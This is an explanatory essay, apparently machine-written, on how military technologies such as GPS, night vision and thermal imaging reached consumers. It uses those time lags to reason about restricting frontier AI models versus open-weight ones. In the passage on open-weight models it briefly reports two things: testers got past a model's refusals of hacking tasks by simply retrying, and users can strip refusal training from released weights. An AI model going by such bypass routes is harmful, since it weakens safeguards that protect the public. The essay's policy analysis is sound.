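# How Fast Military-Grade Capabilities Reach Consumers, and What That Implies for Open Access to Frontier AI

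## What the question asks

In the 1970s, American military planners wanted to be able to stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe without resorting to nuclear weapons, so they decided to threaten the second wave of Soviet forces before it could reach the front. According to an account published in the mid-2010s by the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, the Global Positioning System (GPS) was developed as part of that plan. GPS satellites send time signals that let a receiver calculate its location. Phones now make the same calculation for everyday navigation.

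Other capabilities have gone the same way. At first only a government or a handful of organisations has them, and some years later anyone can buy or download them. The lag is the time from the day a state (or, for AI, a leading developer) first holds a capability to the day the public can get it. Lags now matter in AI policy because a few companies build the most capable systems and other developers then publish slightly weaker ones that anyone can copy. Anyone deciding whether to restrict a powerful model, or how fast to prepare for its copies, needs an estimate of how long the restriction would hold. The history of military technology is one source for that estimate, though it is harder to use than it first appears.

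### What "military-grade" means

In advertising, "military grade" means very little. Ford sold its F-150 pickup as "military grade" in 2015, according to MEL Magazine, and flashlights and baseball bats carry the label too, according to Mental Floss' *What Does 'Military Grade' Really Mean?* The US Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-810 sets out ways of testing equipment for government use, but a company can use the label without running any of the tests, and nobody checks. "Military-spec" is a firmer claim because it refers to a product that meets a written technical specification, according to SlashGear's *What's The Difference Between Military-Grade And Military-Spec?*

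The law uses a narrower definition. Global Sanctions, a reference site on trade restrictions, summarizes a military item as one that was specially designed or modified for military use, or that appears on an official list of military goods. Customs officers can apply this definition, but it is of little use to a forecaster because it depends on why the item was built and what a government has listed. A shop-bought drone that an army uses for scouting is still a civilian product by design, and a government can remove an item from its list without the item changing.

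"Military-grade" here means a level of performance that only states or a very few organisations could reach at some date. People can test whether a product reaches that level, but they first have to choose the level. Finding a position to within a hundred metres and finding it to within a centimetre are different capabilities, and they reached the public at different times. The definition also needs a price, because a device that costs as much as a house has reached far fewer people than one that costs as much as a shirt. The chosen performance and price together are the threshold, and a lag quoted without a threshold is incomplete.

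### The six cases

GPS gives a position almost anywhere on Earth. Night vision lets a person see in near-darkness, and The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, counts it among the inventions that US defence money paid for. Drones are aircraft without a pilot on board; armed forces pioneered them, and hobbyists now fly them in parks. Strong encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it, and governments once tried to keep it largely to themselves. Satellite imagery started with spy satellites, and companies now sell pictures from orbit. Gene sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical letters in DNA, was a state-funded scientific programme and never a weapon. It belongs in the set because reading a whole human genome once took a government-sized budget, and a private person can now order a reading.

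These capabilities spread in different ways. A factory has to build every pair of night-vision goggles, anyone can copy a published encryption method for free, and a satellite company can refuse a customer. A downloadable AI model is much like the encryption method, while a model offered only through a company's service is more like the satellite.

The set of six is also biased because it includes only capabilities that reached the public. Stealth technology, which makes aircraft hard for radar to detect, came out of the same Cold War strategy as GPS, but consumers cannot buy stealth aircraft. A forecaster who studied only these six would conclude that every military capability eventually reaches consumers.

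### Dual-use technology and export control

A dual-use technology has both military and civilian uses, though governments define the term slightly differently. EUR-Lex, the European Union's database of law, defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, groups uses in terrorism and weapons of mass destruction with military uses. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that handles export licences, and the EAR are its Export Administration Regulations. These regulations also cover purely civilian items and some purely military ones that don't warrant control under the separate rules for arms.

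An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Emailing a file abroad or carrying it there in a suitcase counts as exporting it. The EU's regulation lists controlled items under ten headings, including computers, information security, sensors and lasers, and navigation, so several of the six cases fall on the list. A company that wants to sell a listed item outside the EU has to tell its national authority who will use it, where and for what, and keep its records for five years. A licence for a single buyer lasts up to two years. The EU has a standing general authorisation for ten friendly countries, including Japan and the United States. Stealth technology needs permission even to go from one member state to another.

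Export controls restrict sales abroad but not at home, so people in one country may be able to buy something years before people in another. Any lag between military and consumer access is therefore specific to a particular country's public.

### Frontier, closed and open-weight models

The AI systems at issue are models, which are very large collections of numbers called parameters or weights. A developer adjusts these numbers during training until the model does useful things with text, code or images. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

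A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached at a given date. This definition is relative, so a model stops being a frontier model as better ones appear. California's law on frontier developers instead uses a fixed threshold. The National Law Review reports that it covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which would take a machine doing a billion billion operations a second about three years. A fixed threshold is easier to enforce, but a model that crossed it in 2025 will still be over it in 2030, when the model may be ordinary, unless legislators change the threshold (a state department has to review the definitions every year). The relative definition is the useful one for measuring a lag.

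A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights and lets people use it only through the developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. "Open-weight" is a weaker label than "open source", which by its standard definition also requires information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases met that requirement. This hardly affects how a capability spreads, since people can run a model without knowing what it was trained on.

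The developer of a closed model can cut off access after release, as Anthropic, an American AI developer, did in June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but it objected that the demonstration of this method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June,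 according to the timeline of Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. Developers can also limit a closed model to selected users. The US government had asked OpenAI, another American developer, to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

An open-weight model has no such switch, because nobody can recall files that thousands of people have saved. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, gives the clearest short account of the consequences. Once the weights are out, the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model, and people can often undo the training that made it refuse harmful requests. Sometimes they don't need to.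 When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

Closed models aren't fully secure either. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a method that bypasses all of a model's safeguards. Openness is also useful. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, and the supplier can't change the model or take it away.

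### Preparation time

The lag matters because it sets the preparation time, the period in which defenders can use or plan for a capability before it is openly available. Suppose a closed model becomes very good at finding flaws in software. The people who maintain that software can use the model to find and repair their own flaws before an equally good open-weight model lets attackers look for the same flaws unmonitored. In recent measurements that period is short, at about three months on a general index of ability in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and four to seven months for hacking skill in tests by AISI and in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

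Defenders' preparation time can be shorter than the lag. If an open copy appears ten months after a developer first has the capability, and defenders learn of it only after three months, they have seven months to prepare. Secrecy shortens that time, as does an interruption like the one in June 2026, which shut out defenders along with everyone else.

Regulators tend to need longer than a few months. The US government published the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered exports of advanced AI chips, in January 2025. It announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026, and never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which rescinded the rule, also restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain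 other countries. It took effect on publication, but the public has 60 days to comment, which is about two thirds of the lag that Raschka measured.

A forecast can do damage by being too long or too short. Predicting two years when the answer is four months leaves banks and hospitals with unrepaired software. The opposite error may lead a government to think that restricting a model is pointless, when the restriction would have given people a good deal more time to prepare.

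### Where the comparison strains

The main difficulty with using past cases is that most of those capabilities began with states, whereas frontier AI begins in private companies. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the US government paid for more than half of the world's research and development until the mid-1980s and about a tenth by the mid-2010s.

A state that builds a spy satellite has no customers and good reasons to hide what the satellite can see, while a company with investors wants to sell what it has made, so the restricted period for AI may be short from the start. The lag also depends on what counts as public access. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 through its developer's service while the weights stayed private. If that counts, the AI lag is often close to zero. Concerns about open-weight models focus on a later date, when anyone can use the capability and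 the developer can neither monitor nor stop them. GPS has never reached that point, because the US government still runs the satellites even though every phone has a receiver.

The change from the past is less sharp than this suggests. Civilian industry supplied much of the knowledge behind America's wartime radar, and the military built on it. In semiconductors, the Pentagon helped fund SEMATECH, a consortium of chipmakers that started in 1987, and by the mid-1990s its members had voted to stop taking federal money.

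A technology's origin may have little effect on how fast it spreads. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* finds no difference in patent data between the rates at which military and civilian technologies spread, or between military technologies owned by government agencies and those owned by firms. This gives some support for applying past lags between military and consumer use to AI. But published patents leave out what governments kept secret, and they track the spread of ideas among inventors rather than the sale of products to consumers.

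A forecast therefore first needs a definition of the lag, with start and end dates that two people would agree on. GPS is a good case for testing that definition. The next step is to collect cases and correct for the technologies that never reached the public, which a list of familiar gadgets leaves out. The AI lag is worth measuring only after these steps. It can then be adjusted for whatever might lengthen or shorten it and turned into a forecast with a date and a probability, so that somebody can check it later.

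## Choosing the start and end dates of a lag: GPS

The main dates in the history of GPS are well documented, but the lag between military and civilian access can be three years, thirty-five years, or even negative, depending on which two dates a forecaster compares. Forecasters therefore need to choose the dates before calculating the lag, ideally in writing, because someone who has already seen the results can pick whichever pair gives the answer they wanted.

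### The procedure

The first step in dating the lag is to set a capability threshold. For GPS, a reasonable threshold is a position accurate to within about 20 metres, anywhere on Earth and at any hour, from a device that costs a few hundred dollars.

The date a state gets its first working system fits the definition of a lag best as a start date, because that is when the state actually has the capability. The date a government approves the programme is usually too early, since nobody has the capability yet. The date it declares full military service is easy to look up because it is officially announced, but soldiers may have been using the system for years by then.

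The end date depends on what "the public can get it" means. Legal access begins when the public is allowed to have the capability, affordable access when ordinary buyers can pay for it, and usable access when people without training can operate it. These dates can be decades apart. Choosing the last two takes some judgement, so it helps to name a price and a typical user.

### How a receiver finds its position

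Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time at which its signal left and the path of its orbit. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a receiver can turn the signal's delay into a distance. Distances to three satellites would fix a position if the receiver had a perfect clock. It has a cheap one, so it needs a fourth satellite to work out its own clock error. For each satellite, the measured distance is

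ρ = |x − s| + c·b

where s is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light, x is the receiver's position (three unknown numbers) and b is the receiver's clock error (a fourth). Four satellites give four equations, which is enough to solve for all four unknowns.

The original satellites sent a coarse code that anyone could use and a precise code for the military, which could encrypt it. Selective availability, which the military originally called "accuracy denial", was a deliberate error in the public signal. Operators altered the broadcast orbit data and made the satellites' clocks jitter, as Leick explained in *Letter from the Editor* when the practice ended. A clock error of a third of a millionth of a second makes a satellite seem 100 metres nearer or farther than it is. The calculated position wandered unpredictably, usually within 100 metres of the true one, according to Aviation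 Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000). Military receivers could remove the error.

### Civil users were in the plan from 1973

The usual story that President Reagan opened GPS to civilians in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, is mostly wrong. Weeden, a space policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government, found this after checking the records for a 2025 policy study.

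When William Clements, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up the GPS programme with a memo in April 1973, he directed the designers to consider civil users. The Pentagon had recently tried to keep civilians off an earlier satellite navigation system, Transit. The Navy coded Transit's signals but released the codes under civilian pressure in 1967, two years after the system entered service. By 1983 only about 800 of Transit's nearly 39,000 users were military, according to McLaughlin's *The Commercialization of the Global Positioning System* (1997), a paper for a US Air Force staff college. Transit was slow and gave no altitude, but it was good enough for ships. A forecaster whose threshold is "a ship can find its position by satellite" would therefore get a lag of about two years.

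The Defense Department approved GPS on 17 December 1973 and launched the first of its main series of test satellites on 22 February 1978, according to *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study by the research organisation RAND for the White House. It had also launched two refurbished Navy satellites, in 1974 and 1977, to test the clocks. By the end of 1978, four of the new satellites were in orbit, and the military was testing receivers on aircraft, ships and jeeps, and on soldiers carrying 25-pound backpacks.

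In April 1981 the Secretary of Defense published a notice promising civilians worldwide access to the public signal once GPS was operational. The projected accuracy was 200 metres, and officials would review that figure every year.

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet military facilities, and killed all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the White House announced in a press release that civilian aircraft could use GPS once the system became operational, which was expected in 1988. Weeden found no directive or other written order behind the press release, and former officials could not recall any specific change it made to the programme. The 1981 notice came more than two years earlier, although Pace and colleagues call the press release the first US pronouncement on civil use.

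The statement still mattered because it made an obscure military system famous, and officials who wanted better civil service cited it in later arguments inside the government. A forecaster could defend 1983 as the date when civil access became politically hard to withdraw, but not as the date when it began. The promised service also arrived late. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 delayed satellite launches for two years, and the government did not declare initial service until 8 December 1993.

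### From a $100,000 receiver to a $1 component

Companies began selling GPS receivers before the system was finished. Trimble, a California firm, sold its first in October 1984 for $100,000, according to a company history in the trade magazine GPS World. McLaughlin puts the price of the first civil receiver at $150,000 and says it took two people to carry. Either way, it was not a consumer product. Only seven satellites were working, and they gave accurate positions for three or four hours a day.

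Surveyors could work with intermittent satellite coverage because land doesn't move. They also wanted much more accuracy than soldiers did. By measuring the radio wave itself as well as the code it carried, they could reduce errors to around a centimetre per kilometre. Selective availability did not affect this method, according to Penn State's course notes. Surveyors were the first to use some of these techniques, according to Pace and colleagues. If the threshold is accuracy to within a few centimetres, civilians may not have lagged behind the military at all.

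The first receiver designed for consumers was Magellan's NAV 1000, according to *Magellan NAV 1000 GPS receiver, 1991* (Science Museum, London). Magellan showed it at marine trade fairs in the autumn of 1988 and put it on sale in May 1989 (*Magellan marks 25th anniversary handheld GPS*, Trade Only Today). The handheld device ran on six AA batteries and, according to IT-Online (2014), cost $3,000.

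When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the US military had too few GPS receivers, so it bought about 10,000 civilian ones from Trimble and 3,000 from Magellan. Close to 90 percent of the GPS receivers used in the Gulf War were commercial models. In September 1991 the Commerce Department freed civilian receivers from most export licensing.

By the mid-1990s a handheld receiver cost less than $150, according to McLaughlin. A reviewer in the Boston Globe (1997), who had wanted one for years, no longer found them too expensive. The price of the cheapest GPS receiver roughly halved every year from the first Trimble receiver to the $150 handheld, though the two products were very different. By 2000, adding GPS to a device cost about $1 in Hong Kong for buyers ordering a million units a month.

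GPS reached phones last. The chip designer Qualcomm announced successful tests of GPS in mobile phones in November 2004, and Apple added a receiver to the iPhone in 2008. The iPhone's date is a fair one for usable access, since the owner only had to look at a dot on a map.

The military also gained from the civilian market. A 1975 study for the Pentagon estimated that receivers would cost about $25,000 each, or $7,000 if the Pentagon bought nearly 100,000 of them. In 1993 it paid under $1,600 each for about 14,000, and McLaughlin credits much of the saving to civilian sales.

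### Ending the deliberate error

The military first switched on selective availability, a deliberate error in the civilian GPS signal, on 25 March 1990. Receivers sold in the 1980s had worked without this error because satellites with the full feature only began launching in 1989, so civilian accuracy fell in 1990 before it later improved. The military switched the error off a few months later because so many troops in the Gulf were carrying civilian receivers, and restored it on 1 July 1991.

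The Pentagon argued that accurate public signals would help hostile missiles. It also feared that once civilians depended on better accuracy, a president would find it very hard to take it away in a crisis. Pace and colleagues found the missile argument weak for ballistic missiles. GPS would make a Scud 20 to 25 percent more accurate, which they judged unimportant, and the degraded signal would provide most of that gain anyway. They took cruise missiles more seriously because these fly for a long time, and their older guidance systems drift further off course the longer they fly.

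Civilian users had meanwhile learned to correct the error with a technique called differential GPS. An operator places a receiver at a precisely surveyed point. The difference between its known position and the one GPS gives is the error, which is nearly the same for other receivers in the area at that moment. The operator broadcasts a correction, and the other receivers apply it. By 1994 one American company was selling corrections by satellite that, it said, located a moving receiver to within about 40 centimetres. In McLaughlin's paper, an industry source complains that the Pentagon had brought this on itself by giving people a reason to invest in countermeasures early.

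The US Coast Guard also opened a free correction service for harbours in January 1996, with a design accuracy of 10 metres. The Federal Aviation Administration was building the Wide Area Augmentation System to send corrections to aircraft by satellite over the United States. Weeden points out that one federal agency was now undoing another's work. The Pentagon considered the aviation system a threat to national security, but McLaughlin saw an advantage in it, because a free government service would discourage private ones and the government could shut its own service down in a crisis.

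President Clinton settled the dispute in March 1996 with a policy to end selective availability within ten years. The delay was preparation time in the sense used earlier, because it let the military develop ways of denying GPS to an enemy, such as jamming it within one region. The military needed less than half of the ten years. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), Clinton announced that the error would end at midnight on 1 May 2000. He explained that the military had shown it could deny the signal regionally and that, according to threat assessments, the impact on national security would be minimal.

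*President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (Via Satellite, 2000) reported that ending Selective Availability would reduce the expected error from 100 metres to 12 metres, 95 percent of the time. In 2007 the White House announced in a *Statement by the Press Secretary* that the next generation of GPS satellites would not have the feature.

The early date surprised many observers, who had expected 2003 or 2004. Aviation Today collected theories that the aim was to help Al Gore's presidential campaign or to undercut Galileo, Europe's planned satellite system. The magazine itself suggested that the military's study had simply found the error was no longer needed.

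Washington did have reason to fear losing users to foreign systems. The Soviet Union had built a similar system, Glonass, without restricting civilian use, and one American manufacturer made receivers that worked with both. Washington hoped that a free and accurate GPS would make rivals pointless, but the European Union launched the Galileo programme in 1999, and American attempts to talk it out of the project only strengthened support for it. In 2004 the two sides agreed to make their civilian signals work together. China, India and Japan now run systems of their own, and many phones combine signals from several countries, so Washington could no longer deny the public accurate positions by itself, even if it brought back the deliberate error in GPS.

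Weeden draws fairly modest lessons for later decisions on dual-use technology. Governments should not assume they know how fast or in what direction a technology will develop, and they should be realistic about what they can control. Weeden prefers broad guidance to detailed instructions, and advises involving the agencies that will carry out a decision. The 1996 policy is good evidence for the first point, because its ten-year limit and yearly reviews let officials end the restriction early when circumstances changed. But GPS is a single case, and an unusual one, since one government could remove the restriction simply by turning it off.

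Weeden also acknowledges that openness has drawbacks. Civilian signals from different countries use nearby radio frequencies, which makes it easier to jam all of them at once. In 2024, a group of flight operations specialists found that false GPS signals were affecting more than 1,500 flights a day.

### The lags, and which one to use

The table gives the number of years from each possible start date to each possible end date. The dates for the $150 handheld and for phones are approximate.

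| What the public got | From approval (December 1973) | From first launch (February 1978) | From full military service (1995) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published promise of civil access, April 1981 | 7 | 3 | −14 |
| A receiver for about $100,000, October 1984 | 11 | 7 | −11 |
| A handheld for $3,000, May 1989 | 15 | 11 | −6 |
| A handheld for under $150, about 1994 | 20 | 16 | −1 |
| Free corrections near US harbours, January 1996 | 22 | 18 | 1 |
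| The full public signal, May 2000 | 26 | 22 | 5 |
| A receiver in a popular phone, 2008 | 35 | 30 | 13 |

Full military service is a poor start date here. Most of the numbers in that column are negative because, by the time the Air Force finished the system, companies had long been selling receivers and troops had fought a war with them. Counting from approval adds four years in which nobody had GPS. That start date is useful instead for estimating how long the public might wait for the results of a programme that a government starts today.

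The first launch is the best start date for most forecasts, although one satellite can't give a position and a stricter start date would be the fourth launch, later in 1978. The end date depends on what the forecaster is worried about.

For a hostile government or a rich criminal group, the relevant end point is when anyone could buy the capability at any price, which gives seven years. By the early 1990s, Magnavox, an American manufacturer, had sold civilian receivers to more than 60 foreign military forces. For misuse by many people with little money, affordable access is the better end point, which gives about 16 years. A forecast of how a capability will change daily life, or of what careless and untrained people might do with it, should use usable access, which gives about 30 years.

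The 22-year figure measures the time until an ordinary receiver could meet the 20-metre threshold without outside corrections, but it is a misleading guide to how long a restriction will hold. Selective availability was official policy for about ten years, yet within about four years customers could buy a way around it, and within six the government was providing a free one to boats near American harbours. An official who wants to know how long a restriction will be effective should record when it stopped working as well as when the government lifted it.

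A forecast about AI involves a similar choice of end date. It can use the lag at release, which is how far an open-weight model trailed on the day its weights came out, or the current lag, which is how far the best open-weight model trails on a later day.

### What the public still cannot have

The military kept an advantage after 2000, but it is now mostly in resisting interference. The public still can't use the military's encrypted signals, and people who use them are much harder to fool with false signals. The newest, M-code, would let American forces jam civilian GPS across a battlefield and keep using their own signal. Counting from February 1989, when the first satellite able to encrypt its precise code was launched, the lag for the encrypted signal is at least 37 years and hasn't ended. Forecasters call such a lag censored because they know only its minimum length.

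Only some anti-jamming equipment has been released from arms control. One kind of antenna uses several elements to ignore signals from a jammer's direction. The government kept treating these antennas as munitions when the Commerce Department freed civilian receivers in 1991. In August 2025 the State Department (2025) took certain anti-jam antennas off the munitions list, along with systems that protect satellite navigation from jamming and false signals. The change took effect on 15 September 2025, about 34 years after the Commerce Department's decision. The antennas moved to the Commerce Department's less restrictive controls. The official reason, quoted in GPS World's *CRPAs for PNT removed from ITAR list*, was that they "no longer provide a critical military advantage". Some anti-jamming systems stay under arms control because they still provide such an advantage, according to the National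 Law Review.

The rules behind the 34-year figure limited only American exports. Companies elsewhere had been selling such antennas without restrictions for years (RNT Foundation, *First Fix*, 2025), so a buyer outside the United States could often have had one much sooner.

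## Devices that must be manufactured: night vision and drones

GPS got cheap partly because one set of satellites serves everybody, so a buyer pays only for a small chip. Night-vision goggles have no such shared system. They depend entirely on the tubes inside them, and a factory has to build new tubes for each customer. American troops took night scopes to Vietnam in 1965, and the best tubes still cost thousands of dollars. Small camera drones are also manufactured, yet ordinary people could buy a good one within a few years of the first consumer models, and armies ended up buying from the same shops. This difference is mostly due to what is inside each device and who else wanted the parts.

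### How an image intensifier works

Even on a moonless night, starlight and a faint glow from the upper atmosphere reach the ground. An image intensifier tube turns that light into electrons, multiplies them, and turns them back into light.

A lens focuses the scene onto a photocathode, a coating that gives off electrons when light hits it. Brighter parts of the scene release more electrons, so the pattern of electrons matches the picture. A voltage pulls the electrons through a vacuum to the microchannel plate, a thin glass disc about the size of a quarter with millions of microscopic holes. Inside a hole, an electron bounces off the walls and knocks more electrons loose, which do the same. If every collision turned one electron into two, ten collisions would turn one into about a thousand. Each hole amplifies one dot of the picture, so the pattern is preserved.

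The electrons then hit a phosphor screen, which glows where they land. Engineers chose green because the eye is most sensitive to it, according to Invention & Technology's *Seeing In The Dark*, a late-1990s history of night vision. In many tubes, a twisted bundle of optical fibres turns the upside-down picture upright. A good tube can brighten an image up to 100,000 times, but designers limit the whole device to 2,000 or 3,000 times for better contrast and sharpness.

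Night-vision goggles show the wearer a circle about 40 degrees wide, with poor depth. Four pilots flew into sand dunes in the 1991 Gulf War because they misjudged distances through their goggles. People who can afford night vision may therefore still be unable to use it for some tasks. A hiker can use a night-vision scope within minutes, but a helicopter crew needs training and regular retraining.

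### Three generations of tube

The first night vision devices, now called Generation 0, needed an infrared lamp to light the target. Late in the Second World War, German, American and British snipers used these lamps, whose light the eye can't see, with scopes that made it visible. The batteries were heavy, and an enemy with a simple infrared detector could see where the lamp was.

A US Army laboratory at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, eliminated the infrared lamp more or less by accident. In the 1950s, its engineers and the electronics company RCA joined two tubes end to end to make the picture brighter. They first tested the device with visible light, and it worked so well by moonlight and starlight that they never went back to infrared. Adding a third tube made the picture brighter still and turned it the right way up. This design, called Generation I, amplified light 25,000 times and had a range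 of about 400 yards through a rifle scope. The combined tube was 18 inches long. The Army had planned a year of trials in California, but in early 1965 it sent the equipment to Vietnam instead.

Generation II night vision relied on the microchannel plate. The idea was decades old, but nobody had been able to make the holes small enough, either by drilling them or by building the plate from corrugated metal. John Johnson, a physicist at the Army laboratory, thought of etching the holes into a thin disc of optical fibre, and Will Hicks, who had started his glass fibre company in a garage, made it work. The plate replaced Generation I's three stages with a module less than an inch thick, which made the devices small enough to wear as goggles.

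Generation III changed the photocathode to gallium arsenide, a semiconductor that releases more electrons from the same amount of light and lasts much longer. Makers also put a thin film over the microchannel plate to protect the photocathode from stray charged particles. *Gen III Image Intensifier Tubes*, a buyer's guide from the American manufacturer L3Harris, dates these tubes to the 1980s and gives them a life of more than 10,000 hours, compared with about 1,000 for Generation I. From the 1990s, some makers learned to leave out the film, which reduces the halo around bright lights.

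Sellers also advertise "Gen 4" night vision. Laser Focus World's *Night vision devices offer incredible backyard and battlefield views*, from around 2010, treated Gen 4 as a real and mostly classified category. L3Harris follows the US Army, which doesn't recognise it because no military specification defines it. The lower generation labels are unreliable too, so the labels make a poor threshold. The Army's Generation I scope of 1965 needed no lamp, while L3Harris describes a Generation I tube that does need one, has a range of 75 to 100 yards, and is much closer to the cheap scope in a sporting-goods shop.

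### Why so few firms make the best tubes

Invention & Technology reported that making a pair of goggles took more than 400 steps and 200 chemicals. Much of the work happens in a vacuum, in rooms cleaner than an operating theatre, because a particle almost too small to measure can ruin a tube. The share of usable units had risen over the years from below 10 percent to 85 percent.

Newcomers struggle because small failure rates compound over hundreds of steps. If each of 400 steps worked 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, fewer than 2 percent of products would survive them all. An 85 percent yield needs each step to work about 99.96 percent of the time. A company learns to do that by making many defective tubes, and only a customer like the Pentagon will pay for them.

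Two American firms, ITT and Litton, made the tubes in the late 1990s. After a series of takeovers, there are still two makers in the United States. L3Harris owns the former Litton business, and the Israeli-owned Elbit Systems of America bought the former ITT business in 2019. Photonis in Europe makes improved Generation II tubes, and Russian and Chinese factories make their own. Phone companies have no use for image intensifiers, so no larger civilian industry paid to make the process cheap.

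Civilians also had to wait behind the Army. Around 2010 the chief flight nurse of an air ambulance service in Tennessee told Laser Focus World that military night-vision gear was only then becoming available to services like his, after the wars in the Middle East had absorbed the supply for years. By contrast, when the Army ran short of GPS receivers, it bought civilian ones.

### Dates and prices

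The military dates below draw on Invention & Technology and L3Harris, and the prices on Laser Focus World. The civilian dates are estimates that may be off by several years, because no single product launch marks them.

| Generation | US military service | On sale to ordinary Americans | Price around 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (starlight, no lamp) | 1965 | early 1990s | $100–400 |
| II (microchannel plate) | 1970s | 1990s | $1,000–1,500 |
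| III (gallium arsenide) | 1980s | 1990s | $5,000–10,000 |

Specialists could buy night vision earlier. One New Jersey company had been selling image intensifiers to astronomers since about 1980, and the cheap Generation I scopes of the 1990s came largely from factories in the former Soviet Union. By the late 1990s fishermen, tugboat crews and people with night blindness were buying image tubes, because American makers had lost military orders and sought other customers.

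The lag to the first consumer sale at any price seems to have shortened with each generation of night vision, from about 25 years to perhaps 10 or 15. But Generation III devices are still expensive. In the mid-2020s American dealers were asking roughly $3,000 to $4,000 for a PVS-14, the single-eye Generation III device that the Army issues. That is less than in 2010, but after about 40 years a buyer with a few hundred dollars still cannot buy a Generation III device, so the lag at that price is censored, meaning its full length is not yet known.

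### Who may buy, and the ITT case

Federal law lets Americans buy and own Generation III night vision goggles, including the kind soldiers wear. States add a few limits. California bans rifle scopes that work with an infrared lamp, and many states restrict hunting at night.

Military night-vision goggles are on the US Munitions List, so even a hunter who takes a pair on a trip overseas needs a State Department licence. The Commerce Department controls exports of many weaker devices. For the best tubes, the government looks at the figure of merit, which is the tube's sharpness (in line pairs per millimetre) multiplied by its signal-to-noise ratio. A tube with 64 line pairs and a ratio of 30 scores 1,920. L3Harris is not allowed to ship its highest-scoring tubes overseas, but in a sales guide it tells foreign customers that its lower-scoring ones still beat the competition.

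The best-known enforcement case concerned drawings and data more than goggles. According to the Department of Justice's *ITT Corporation to Pay $100 Million Penalty and Plead Guilty* (2007), ITT, then the Army's leading night-vision supplier, admitted sending classified material abroad. Between March and August 2001 the company sent technical data to China, Singapore and Britain without a licence, including data on a filter that protects goggles against lasers. ITT also left important facts out of its export reports from 2000 to 2004, and knew it was breaking its licences well before it told the State Department.

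ITT became the first major defence contractor convicted of a crime under the Arms Export Control Act. The $100 million consisted of a $2 million fine, $28 million in forfeited proceeds, $20 million to the State Department and a $50 million penalty that prosecutors suspended for five years. ITT could reduce the suspended penalty by one dollar for every dollar it invested in better night vision for American troops.

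The government plainly needed the firm. The State Department's *ITT Night Vision Debarment* barred only the night-vision division from exporting, with exceptions. The Army kept ordering, and ITT delivered its millionth Generation III tube in the year of the conviction, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *U.S. Army Awards ITT $174.7 Million Night Vision Order*. A technology with two suppliers is easy to guard because officials have only two factories to watch, but the threat of punishment is weaker.

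### Thermal cameras, a second route

A thermal camera also lets people see at night, and it needs no light. Everything gives off infrared radiation according to its temperature, and the camera makes a picture from the differences. It shows objects through smoke and camouflage, though in less detail than an intensifier. Texas Instruments built the first such systems for the military in the late 1950s. Their detectors worked only when cooled to −196 °C, which kept the systems large and expensive.

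In the 1980s, under secret military contracts, Honeywell and Texas Instruments developed infrared sensors that work at room temperature. In Honeywell's version, each pixel is a tiny plate held just above a chip. Incoming infrared warms the plate by a very small fraction of a degree, which changes its electrical resistance, and the chip measures that change. These sensors need no vacuum tube or cooler, and chip factories can make them by the wafer. The US government declassified the technology in 1992, and Honeywell licensed it to other companies.

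Cadillac offered a thermal night-driving display as an option in its 2000 models. Around 2010, a thermal system for a helicopter still cost about $80,000, according to Laser Focus World. In 2014, FLIR and Seek Thermal sold thermal cameras that attached to phones for $349 and $199, respectively. Thermal cameras became affordable to ordinary consumers 22 years after declassification and more than 50 years after the first military systems.

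These cameras differ in resolution. The first FLIR attachment had 80 by 60 thermal pixels, while a military-style binocular that the same company sold around 2010 had 640 by 480, or 64 times as many. American export rules are also looser for thermal cameras that take nine frames a second or fewer, so manufacturers limit the frame rate of their consumer models to qualify.

### Kyllo v. United States

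Police used thermal cameras long before plumbers did, and this led the US Supreme Court to consider when a technology has reached the public. In January 1992 a federal agent suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home in Florence, Oregon. Growing it indoors takes strong lamps, which give off heat. The agent scanned the house with a thermal camera for a few minutes from a car across the street and found that the garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest. A judge issued a search warrant based partly on that evidence, and agents found more than a hundred plants.

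The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and in 2001 the Court ruled by five votes to four that scanning a house from the street is a search. Under Justice Antonin Scalia's test, the police need a warrant if their device reveals details of the home that they could otherwise have learned only by going in, and if the device is not "in general public use".

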